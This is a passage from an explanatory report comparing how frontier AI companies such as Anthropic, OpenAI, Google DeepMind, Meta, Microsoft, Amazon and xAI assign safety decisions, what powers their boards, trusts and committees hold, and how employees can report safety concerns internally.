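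### Who is OpenAI's head of safety?

Jain took over from Johannes Heidecke, whose departure became public in July 2026. Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021 and became head of safety systems in 2024. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that Jain became interim head while OpenAI looked for a permanent replacement. The company's August statement left out the word "interim" but did not announce a permanent appointment.

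Jain's reporting line changed at the same time. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was VP of Research and Safety. In September, Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails* described Glaese as the vice president overseeing safety work and Jain as the person who oversees safety. So Glaese appears to be the more senior executive, with Jain running the safety organisation.

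Stan counts this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI has put its safety organisation under a research leader. The argument for this is that safety staff who work alongside researchers can see problems early in training and change how a model develops, instead of testing a finished product. But the leader responsible for research progress also supervises people whose findings could slow it down. Anthropic has a similar but more concentrated conflict if Jared Kaplan is still both RSO and chief science officer.

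Neither Jain nor Glaese has the RSO's formal power. Under the Preparedness Framework, the leader of the safety organisation shares oversight of the policy with the SAG, but the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. The framework sets no conditions on who the designee is, so OpenAI could choose Glaese, Jain or someone else.

### Councils at Google DeepMind, executives at Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

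The frameworks that the other large American developers published in 2025 describe decisions in less detail. Companies revise these documents often, so some titles and procedures may have changed since.

Google DeepMind gives its councils more formal authority than OpenAI gives the SAG. Under version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from February 2025, staff prepare a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold, a test result that warns of a dangerous ability before the model fully has it. Corporate governance bodies then review and approve the plan. Google's examples are the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google Trust & Compliance Council. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work.)

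In April 2025 the company said that Shane Legg, a co-founder and its chief AGI scientist, led the AGI Safety Council. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the senior director of responsibility, co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council. These are senior insiders, as at Anthropic, but a council spreads the decision among more people and makes it harder to know whom to hold responsible. Google presents the three bodies as examples, so it can choose which of them considers a plan. It does not explain what happens if two of them disagree or if the chief executive rejects their view.

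If a model reaches a critical capability level, a governance body at Google also has to find the model's safety case adequate before general release. In September 2025, version 3.0 of Google's Frontier Safety Framework extended this approach to large-scale internal deployments of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. Google therefore required safety cases for some internal use a year before OpenAI published its guidelines for training.

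At Meta, executives make the safety decisions under version 1.1 of its Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025. The research or product team first reviews the remaining risk, with help from reviewers in other fields when needed. A leadership team can then approve the release, ask for more testing or require more safeguards. Meta does not identify the members of that team. Inside the company, the framework allows only a core research team to use a model that Meta rates as high risk, and only a small number of experts to use one that it rates as critical.

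Microsoft is slightly more precise. Under its Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025, staff send their assessment and a recommendation to the executive officers responsible for the company's AI governance programme. Staff must argue that the safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The officers or their delegates make the final decision. Microsoft also places the framework under its ordinary corporate controls, including internal audit and board oversight. Internal auditors are useful because they normally work outside the chain of command that approved the product, though they may not know enough about AI to challenge a technical judgment.

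Under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework, also from February 2025, the testing team reports any model over a critical capability threshold to the senior vice president in charge of the team that built it, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. Sending it to all three makes it harder for the executive with the most to gain from a launch to suppress the report. "Senior leadership" reviews the safeguards and decides whether to launch, but that term is vague, and Amazon does not specify whether the chief security officer can block a launch.

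### Risk owners at xAI and the Chinese developers

xAI takes a different approach in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025. It assigns risk owners, each responsible for reducing a particular kind of risk, such as the misuse of its Grok models for biological weapons or cyberattacks. An owner has a clear job and cannot assume that a colleague is dealing with the problem. xAI did not publish the owners' names, however, and being responsible for reducing a risk is not the same as having the authority to stop a release.

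xAI's framework relies partly on numerical limits. For example, xAI required that a model answer restricted questions less than one time in 20 in its tests. A fixed limit makes it harder for an executive to explain away a bad result. But the result depends heavily on the questions, and someone at xAI still has to choose them and decide whether the limit is strict enough.

The leading Chinese developers publish little that allows a comparison. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek still had not published frameworks in July 2026. All three, or their parent companies, were among 17 Chinese companies that signed voluntary safety commitments organised by an industry alliance in December 2024. The signatories agreed to set up safety teams or similar structures, but the commitments do not show who in each company can stop a model.

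The nearest Chinese equivalent to the American frameworks comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that trains its own models. It published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, in July 2025. The framework sorts models into green, yellow and red zones, and a developer should suspend development or deployment of a model in the red zone. The two organisations offered it for other developers to adopt, so we cannot learn from it how DeepSeek or Alibaba makes decisions.

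The Chinese government also has a say before many public launches, which American regulators mostly lack. Since 2023, providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to complete a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. But the rules apply to public services and are largely about content, so they provide no obvious check on a dangerous model that a company uses only internally.

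### What the documents leave out

None of these frameworks shows how often executives reject their advisers' recommendations. OpenAI, for instance, promises to publish its reasons for major deployments, but not what the SAG recommended. A company whose executives regularly ignore the advice could publish documents very similar to those of one that always follows it.

The frameworks also do little to protect an adviser who objects. OpenAI sets the length of a SAG member's term but does not protect members from removal, and Anthropic does not protect its RSO from removal either. Another gap is that OpenAI and Microsoft both let the responsible executives delegate the final decision without requiring the delegate to be independent of the product.

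The table compares the arrangements. "Not specified" means the framework does not clearly assign the role, though the company may have an internal rule.

| Company and framework | Who recommends | Who decides | Who oversees | One person responsible? | Internal deployment covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Subject experts, who draft the Risk Report | The chief executive and the RSO jointly | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Yes, the RSO, though the policy names only the post | Yes, for models that add significant risk |
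| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025), with later posts | The SAG | The chief executive or a designee | The SSC; also the Irish company's board for EU purposes | No separate officer; final decisions rest with the chief executive or designee | Partly in the framework; since 2026, a safety review before staff use |
| Google DeepMind, versions 2.0 and 3.0 (2025) | Staff, who prepare response plans and safety cases | One or more internal councils | The AGI Safety Council reviews how the company carries out the framework | No | Yes, for large-scale use of models that could greatly speed up AI research |
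| Meta, version 1.1 (February 2025) | Research or product teams, with other reviewers as needed | A leadership team | Not specified | No | Partly, through limits on staff access |
| Microsoft (February 2025) | Staff who assess the model | Executive officers for AI governance or their delegates | Internal audit and the board | No | Not specified |
| Amazon (February 2025) | The testing team reports results | Senior leadership | Not specified | No | Not specified; the rules centre on public release |
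| xAI (August 2025) | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | One owner for each kind of risk | Not specified |
| Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek | No published framework (July 2026) | No published framework | No published framework | No published framework | No published framework |

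## Can a board or a trust overrule the executives?

The safety committee on the OpenAI Foundation's board has the formal power to stop a release. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) helps choose the company's directors, but it must approve a Risk Report only in one unusual case. At Google, Meta and Microsoft, ordinary corporate boards oversee AI safety along with everything else. The one full test of a board's power came in November 2023, when OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and he returned to the job five days later.

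### Who the trustees are and what they control

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. But only shareholders can sue to enforce that balance, so the legal form mostly gives directors permission to put safety ahead of profit. Anthropic added the trust in 2023 to influence who those directors would be. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes the trust as the company's main innovation.

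The trust has five seats. Anthropic says it insulates the trustees from any financial interest in the company and looks for experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The chair, Neil Buddy Shah, comes from global health. Newer trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That seems fair for these three, who are well placed to notice a bad process but would need expert help to challenge a claim about what a model can do.

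The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, that lets it elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. Its share of the board grew over time and as the company raised money. In December 2023 it chose one director out of five, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. In May 2025 it appointed Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings. Advanced Television's *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025) quotes Shah and Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, praising the choice, so the trust was not overruling the executives.

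The trustees cannot fire anyone at Anthropic. A spokesperson told TheWrap in 2023 that this would remain true even after the trust had chosen most of the board, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* found no such power in the company's 2026 prospectus. To overrule the chief executive, Dario Amodei, the trustees would have to persuade the directors to act, or replace some of them and hope that the new ones would. That could work in a long dispute about the company's direction, but it is a slow way to stop a model due out next week.

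### What the stock market listing changed

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. Its S-1 registration statement, filed on 26 October, divides the stock into five classes with very different rights.

| Class | Who holds it | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, among others | One vote per share; together 49.9% of the vote on general matters |
| F | Founder LLC, a company whose members are the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters |
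| T | The LTBT | Elects and removes the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on a few special matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Google and Amazon | None, unless the law requires it |

General matters include shareholder proposals and the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. A majority of the seven founders decides how to vote the Class F share, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, so four people can settle any of these questions while all seven remain. Their control does not depend on how much of the company they own. Dario Amodei had only about 2% before the listing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Public shareholders can vote on these matters, but they cannot win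 if the founders vote the other way. A column in the Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), overstated this by complaining that public shareholders would have no voice at all.

The trust's majority is also weaker than it sounds. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the board has seven seats. The trust elects three directors, and the other shareholders, led by the founders, elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control. If this account is right, the trust can be sure of only three of the seven votes in a serious dispute with the founders. The seventh director would be the hardest for either side to remove, and so might be the most independent.

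Daniela Amodei sits on that nominating committee. Nasdaq, where Anthropic listed, normally requires such committees to be independent of management, but it exempts "controlled companies". The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* points out that Anthropic qualifies because the trust can elect most of the board. Because the trust has this power, an executive can help decide who fills the seat that the trust needs for a majority.

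Shareholders have always had a way to change or remove the trust. Before the listing, a large enough majority could do it without the trustees' consent. Fortune (2026) reported on a paper that judged Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's, and described this "kill switch" as the key difference. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* puts the threshold in the old charter at 85% of the voting power, so nearly all the big investors would have had to agree.

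Under Anthropic's new structure, the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together, according to thezvi. Employees' Class E votes are almost entirely proportional to the shares they have pledged to charity, so the votes go disproportionately to people who have given up some of their financial interest. Google and Amazon hold non-voting stock and so have little direct leverage over the trust. This protects the trust from outside investors, but the trust is meant to check the people who run Anthropic, who can now override it.

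The founders' control could end. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, if fewer than three of them remain in Founder LLC for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the Class F and Class E shares disappear without compensation. The directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover harder. The trust would be much stronger, but this might not happen for decades, and many of the most important decisions about advanced AI could come first.

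Anthropic warned investors that the interests of the trust, Founder LLC and the individual founders may differ from those of other shareholders, and that this structure could make it harder to remove directors or complete an unwanted merger, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*. The company also said it might make decisions that conflict with its financial interests, and may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its mission. It said the structure has no direct precedent among public companies.

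These are warnings that Anthropic might be too cautious for its shareholders, but the public has more reason to worry that it will not be cautious enough. Experts interviewed for La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* thought the company had wide leeway to decide whether it was benefiting society. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, said the real test would come when the public benefit became costly.

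### Hearing about a decision and having to approve it

The trust also has some powers over safety decisions under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Anthropic added three of them in version 3.2, in April 2026. The trust can request an external review of all or part of a Risk Report, it must approve the company's choice of reviewers, and it is entitled to regular briefings on model training, tests of dangerous abilities, safeguards and risk analyses.

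None of these powers lets the trust block a model. Like the board, it normally receives each Risk Report after the executives have approved it. But if marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic needs approval from both the board and the trust.

The trust has much more power over a decision if the executives need its approval first, because the trustees can then block it by not agreeing. If the trustees hear about the decision only afterwards, they have to organise opposition to something already under way. By then customers may have built products on the model, and withdrawing it would cost far more than delaying it would have.

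If a trustee reads a Risk Report and suspects that Anthropic has underestimated how much a model helps with biological weapons, the trust could ask for an external review. The company would ask the reviewers to comment within 30 days. The RSP does not require Anthropic to suspend the model in the meantime, or to follow the reviewers' advice even if they agree with the trustee. Because the reports are periodic, the model might already have been in use for some time.

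The review power is still worth having because it gives the trustees a source of information besides the executives. The trustees also approve the reviewers, so the company cannot choose a friendly one on its own. The trust had not asked for a review by the time of the August 2026 Risk Report. The trustees may have been satisfied with what they had heard, but without a past review, we know little about how the company would respond to one.

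Anthropic's certificate of incorporation also entitled the trustees to advance notice of some important board actions, according to the 2023 article on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. This notice helps with events such as a sale of the company, but not with a model release that the executives can approve without a board vote.

The board now has a safety and risk committee. The Standard reports that its members are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan has useful experience in an industry where regulators routinely hold back products until the evidence is good enough. But the current RSP gives duties to the board as a whole and does not mention the committee.

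### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024. Two leaders of the company's safety work had just left, and one of them, Jan Leike, said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* recounts. Altman, the chief executive, was one of the committee's first members, so he was helping to oversee his own decisions. In September 2024 he left and the SSC became an independent oversight committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI said the committee and the full board could delay a release until the company had dealt with their safety concerns.

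The SSC's position became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, under the control of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had spent a year reviewing the plan, because they supervise charities and the nonprofit was giving up some of its rights. They let the restructuring go ahead on conditions, including these:

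- The SSC stays a committee of the Foundation's board rather than the company's.
- It can require more safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- Its chair does not sit on the company's board, but can attend its meetings and see the information its directors receive.
- On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission and not shareholders' returns.
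- The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is in a stronger position than Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The committee can stop a particular model directly, without first changing who sits on a board. OpenAI also made its promises to two public officials with legal powers over charities, so it can't quietly drop them as it could a company policy. Anthropic's trust has no comparable outside enforcer.

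The main weakness is that the Foundation and the company share most of their directors. Bret Taylor chairs both boards, and when the new structure began, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not sit on the company's board. Directors who have approved a commercial plan on the company's board may find it hard to reject part of it on the Foundation's. The attorneys general therefore required the Foundation to have, within a year, at least two directors who were not on the company's board, including the SSC's chair.

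Paul Christiano's appointment in 2026 fits that requirement. He joined the Foundation's board and the SSC, and will attend the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer, according to the OpenAI Foundation. Few people have a better technical background for the job. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, contributed to the method of training models on human feedback, and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on aligning advanced AI with human interests. TheWrap listed him among Anthropic's trustees in 2023, so he has now served on both companies' oversight bodies.

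Christiano is also a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates frontier models. Because of his appointment, he will take no part there in matters involving OpenAI or in any model evaluations. The recusal is proper, but it removes a leading expert from the US government's testing.

Kolter testified that the SSC twice formally requested a delay, which is some evidence that it uses its influence. The requests also suggest that it learned about those models early enough to act. They do not establish whether OpenAI would have obeyed an order to stop a release it badly wanted.

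The conditions may also change. An expert quoted by Fortune said that if the structure makes it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price, it would not be surprising for OpenAI to ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement. The attorneys general would have to agree, which is some protection.

### Ordinary boards at Google, Meta and Microsoft

Google, Meta and Microsoft have no trust or nonprofit above the executives. Their directors oversee AI safety as one of many risks, along with privacy, competition law and financial reporting. At Google, the safety councils that approve DeepMind's plans are several levels below the board of Alphabet, the parent company, so a disagreement might never reach the directors.

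A board's power over executives also depends on who controls the shareholder votes. Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive and holds a majority of its votes, so he could soon replace a board that overruled him on a model. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together have similar voting control over Alphabet, although neither is its chief executive. Microsoft has no controlling shareholder, so its board is the freest of the three to dismiss a chief executive.

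Even a board that is independent of the chief executive may not be free to put safety first. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, gave La Nación the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk's offer was so high that refusing it would have breached the directors' duties to shareholders, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered other things. An ordinary company's board can usually justify delaying a dangerous model, because a disaster would also hurt shareholders, but it would have more trouble justifying a large sacrifice to prevent harm that falls mainly on other people.

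Shareholders have not been an effective check on Meta's executives. Activist shareholders tried for years to raise children's safety at the company's annual meetings, but Meta resisted, according to The Straits Times. Meta later agreed, in August 2026, to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns on the subject.

### What happened when OpenAI's board used its power

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The directors had full legal authority to dismiss him. They governed a nonprofit and had no duty to increase profits for investors in the business it controlled.

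OpenAI's board gave in to pressure and reinstated Sam Altman five days after dismissing him. Microsoft, the company's main investor, had offered jobs to Altman and to staff who wanted to follow him. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave. Many of them held valuable equity, as Time notes, and the crisis put a valuation of more than $80 billion at risk. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had voted for the dismissal, left the board.

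The directors also seem to have been poorly informed before the crisis. Toner later said that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. A board cannot stop a release it does not know is coming, and it cannot easily prove that something is wrong when the executives hold most of the evidence. The directors gave the public and the staff few specific reasons for the dismissal, so employees had little cause to take their side.

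A board may still be able to overrule an AI company's executives on a smaller decision, such as delaying one model. The OpenAI crisis tested whether directors could remove a popular chief executive, which is much harder. A law firm's review for OpenAI's new board found that Altman's dismissal had resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required removal. A committee that can point to a bad test result and ask for another month of work gives employees far less reason to revolt than a board that fires their chief executive.

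To overrule the executives on a release, the directors need to see the results beforehand and hear from staff who disagree, and at least some directors must be able to judge the evidence for themselves. The SSC now comes closer to meeting these conditions than the 2023 board did. Kolter and Christiano understand the technology, and Kolter has a right to the information that the company's directors see. Anthropic's board and trust usually see the internal criticism of a Risk Report too late to overrule the release.

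After OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in 2023, worried investors and customers asked Anthropic whether the same thing could happen there. Time reports that Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told everyone who asked that it could not. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that she could see it happening. Israel was right that the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive, but a majority of the directors could, and they would then face the same pressure from staff and investors as OpenAI's board did.

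That pressure has probably grown. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, according to thezvi, and now that its shares trade publicly, a fight between the board and the founders would affect their price within minutes. OpenAI's Foundation also has a financial interest, because it holds a large stake in the company it controls. If the SSC halts an important model, the Foundation could lose money it would otherwise have spent on charity.

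## How does an employee report a safety concern inside the company?

At Anthropic and OpenAI, an employee who thinks the company has broken its safety rules can raise it with colleagues, write to the compliance team or use an anonymous reporting line. Both companies publish their policies for handling such reports. Google, Meta and xAI also have channels but publish much less about them. Each company investigates itself, so it matters who receives the report and whether that person took part in the decision being reported.

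### The 2024 dispute over OpenAI's contracts

Reporting channels became a public issue in May 2024, when the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement clause, which forbade them to criticise the company or disclose that the clause existed. Those who refused to sign risked losing equity they had already earned. Sam Altman apologised, and OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's earned equity. It released former employees from the clause unless the clause also bound the company.

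In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to encourage open criticism, and to give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed.

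The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit founded that year to support insiders at AI companies, has since called on firms to publish their whistleblowing policies. Its open call, *AI Companies*, repeats the letter's claim that staff are "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public".

Insiders complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, that OpenAI's agreements seemed to require staff to seek permission before taking concerns to regulators. The complaint became public in July 2024. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, OpenAI insisted that it had never tried to prevent such disclosures. In October 2024, the company became the first frontier developer to publish its whistleblowing policy.

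That policy was three pages long and put the legal team in charge of reports. Transformer pointed out the conflict of interest, since the same lawyers would defend the company if a dispute followed. Employees' contracts also affect the internal channel, because an employee who can safely go to a regulator or the press has some leverage if the company ignores a report. OpenAI's exit papers had threatened to take much of that leverage away.

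### Reporting a skipped test at Anthropic

Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy in December 2025. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) noted that no scandal or regulator had forced it to. Anthropic revised the policy in February 2026 and published the new version in March. The policy covers noncompliance reports, meaning reports that the company may have broken its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Other misconduct comes under separate policies that Anthropic had not published, which AIWI found confusing.

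An employee has three ways to raise a possible breach:

- asking about it informally, which does not start an investigation
- emailing the compliance team
- using an anonymous hotline run by an outside company

Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* also lists an emergency system for incidents where people may be misusing its services, and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements.

Suppose an engineer at Anthropic believes that colleagues skipped a required test of whether a new model can help people make biological weapons. The engineer might start by asking informally, because it may be unclear whether the test was required. Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance in 2024, and staff may have replaced this one with something better. A short conversation could settle the matter, but an informal question is not a report, so presumably the company does not have to document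 it or tell the board.

If the answer is unconvincing, the engineer can email the compliance team. This is probably the quickest way to get the facts checked, because investigators can ask the engineer which test is missing and where the records are. However, the engineer has to give their name and trust the investigators with it.

The hotline only partly avoids that problem. In December 2025, the policy named NAVEX, a company that runs reporting lines for many employers, as the provider. NAVEX can keep the engineer's name out of the report, but the details may still identify the engineer. If only four people knew that the test had not taken place, their manager could probably guess who complained.

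Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic must investigate a report promptly, take proportionate corrective action if the report is true, and document what it finds. The Responsible Scaling Officer handles these reports, but the policy does not specify who carries out the investigation. In a 2025 survey for the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic said that its whistleblowing function could start investigations, even into senior managers, without management's approval and could hire outside experts.

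Anthropic's board receives an update every quarter on all reports, including those that turned out to be unfounded. This lets directors notice if the company keeps dismissing similar complaints. The company must notify the board promptly only if it decides that a report is true and involves a material safety risk. It can then choose whether to tell the public as well.

The company could therefore agree that the test was missing, run it late, get a reassuring result and decide that the breach was not material. The directors might not hear about it for up to three months, and by then customers could have been using the model for weeks. The engineer might also wait a long time for an answer. In its July 2026 assessment, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic no points for acknowledging reports within seven days, giving feedback within three months or allowing an appeal.

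### If the complaint is about the Responsible Scaling Officer

Now suppose the engineer has evidence that the RSO knew about the missing test and approved the release anyway. Under the policy Anthropic published in December 2025, reports normally went to the RSO, but reports about the RSO went to the company's president.

The current RSP goes further, because a board member must be among the recipients of such a report.

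The noncompliance policy does not exactly match this promise. It directs such a report to "another senior leader" without mentioning the board, and Anthropic has redacted the names in the public copy. Staff can presumably see the names, but outsiders cannot check whether the recipients are independent of the RSO.

Both documents could be accurate if the senior leader is Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president and a director. That would satisfy the wording of the RSP, but it would be a weak safeguard, because she co-founded the company with Jared Kaplan, the apparent RSO, and is the chief executive's sister. A director from outside the company would be much better placed to hear this complaint.

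It is also possible that Anthropic has a suitable arrangement but has not updated the policy to describe it. The Future of Life Institute scored the company 0 out of 10 on whether it has a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, which suggests that its assessors did not find one in the policy.

The RSP has no equivalent rule for a complaint about the chief executive. The engineer could send it to the RSO, but the RSO and the chief executive may have made the disputed decision together.

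### The same complaint at OpenAI

OpenAI's January 2026 policy is much broader than Anthropic's. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers workplace conduct, business practices and AI safety, and applies to contractors and interns as well as employees. It defines an AI safety concern as any good-faith concern that OpenAI's products, models or services could harm customers, other people or society. Examples include:

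- failing to comply with the Preparedness Framework
- gaps in red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses
- inadequate safeguards against a known risk
- new risks from a model's growing abilities

OpenAI encourages employees to raise safety concerns in ordinary discussions about research and launches, because people need a lot of context to judge these concerns. At any time, employees can also go to the Compliance team or use the Integrity Line, which Compliance manages. The line accepts anonymous reports, and investigators can send questions through it without learning who the employee is. OpenAI says it cannot access the technical data that would identify the employee.

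How OpenAI handles a report about a skipped test depends on how Compliance classifies it. Intentionally breaking a safety policy counts as misconduct. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and checks for conflicts of interest before assigning it to a team. An investigator then gathers documents, interviews the people involved and determines whether anyone broke the rules. Except in unusual circumstances, the engineer who filed the report gets an update within 30 days.

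If the engineer instead thinks the team chose the wrong test or misunderstood what the framework required, that is an AI safety concern. OpenAI says its review of such concerns is not a formal investigation. Compliance consults subject experts and asks whether the right people made the decision with enough information. It can then conclude that they did, or take the matter to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) or the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC). The policy sets no deadline for the review, but Compliance tells the employee when it has finished.

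This approach has some merit, because many safety disputes are honest disagreements, and a misconduct investigator would be poorly qualified to judge whether a biology test was hard enough. A formal inquiry might also make colleagues defensive about a mistake they would otherwise have fixed.

But the review checks who made the decision and what they knew, so it could leave a bad decision in place. Suppose the chief executive releases a model against the SAG's advice, as OpenAI's framework allows. Compliance could reasonably find that the right person had decided with all the relevant information, even if the engineer was correct about the danger.

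The engineer also has no guaranteed way to put the case to the SSC, because Compliance and its experts decide whether to escalate it. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) criticises the policy for offering no direct route to the committee and no appeal. It also finds no separate process for handling misconduct by senior leaders, although OpenAI may notify the board's Audit Committee of serious allegations.

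OpenAI's policy forbids retaliation, which means harming a person's job or standing because they raised a concern. Its definition includes subtle forms, such as repeatedly isolating someone, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management". A manager could therefore give a poor review to an employee who raised a concern and claim that the two were unrelated. Employees may also report to a public authority without telling OpenAI first, and the policy links to the California attorney general's whistleblower page.

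### What Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI disclose

Google publishes a code of conduct that tells staff how to raise concerns and forbids retaliation, but keeps its detailed whistleblowing policies internal. In its survey answers to the Future of Life Institute, it described an unusually complete system in which employees could report to a board member, an ethics officer, lawyers, human resources or an outside party. Google said its whistleblowing function included AI experts. It also said it would acknowledge reports within 7 days, give updates within 30 and reach an outcome within 90. If it missed a deadline, the employee could go to the company's leaders or to regulators.

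On paper, this would serve the engineer better than Anthropic's or OpenAI's policy. But Google's own account is the only evidence outsiders have, and the institute still gave Google 0 for prompt acknowledgement in both later assessments. According to AIWI, an earlier comparison of more than 70 companies' whistleblowing systems in the Netherlands placed Google among the bottom three.

Meta's code of conduct refers to a Whistleblower and Complaint Policy that is not public. The company told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that it was developing a further procedure for AI risks. Employees will be able to report breaches of Meta's newer safety policy (the Advanced AI Scaling Framework) or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can remain anonymous.

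All these reports end up with Meta's internal governance function, its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk. These people can act quickly on a technical problem. But a report might well criticise a decision one of them made, and Meta describes no alternative recipient for that case.

Under Microsoft's 2025 Frontier Governance Framework, employees can use the company's ordinary corporate channels to raise concerns about the framework or AI governance generally, with the option of anonymity and protection from retaliation. The Future of Life Institute does not score Microsoft, but cites it as a large company that is open about its whistleblowing system and publishes annual statistics. Such figures help readers judge whether people use a channel, but readers can learn little about AI safety from totals for a company of Microsoft's size.

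xAI has described a much more limited system. In the institute's 2025 survey, it listed only violations of laws and regulations as explicitly covered by its policy. Staff could report to their manager, the legal department, human resources or a public authority. The policy allowed anonymous reports but specified no technical measures to protect them, no deadlines and no particular forms of retaliation that it prohibited. An engineer there who reported a skipped test might have to argue that skipping it was illegal. This is easier now that California requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

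The Future of Life Institute found no public whistleblowing policy at DeepSeek or Z.ai. Alibaba tells employees in its code of ethics to report violations to a compliance officer, and Mistral says it has a formal policy and an anonymous channel.

| Company | Public policy | Who can receive a safety report | Anonymous reports | Deadlines for a reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, for breaches of the RSP | The compliance team, the RSO or another executive; a board member if it concerns the RSO | Yes, through an outside hotline | None published |
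| OpenAI | Yes, for misconduct and safety concerns | Managers and Compliance, which can escalate to the SAG or SSC | Yes, with two-way messages | 2 business days and 30 days for misconduct; none for safety concerns |
| Google | Code of conduct only | A board member, an ethics officer, lawyers, human resources or an outside party | Yes | 7, 30 and 90 days, according to its survey answers |
| Meta | Code of conduct and harassment policy | The governance function, Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk, under the planned procedure | Yes, under the planned procedure | None published |
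| xAI | No | Managers, lawyers, human resources or a public authority | Yes, without specified technical protection | None |

### What employees may say in public

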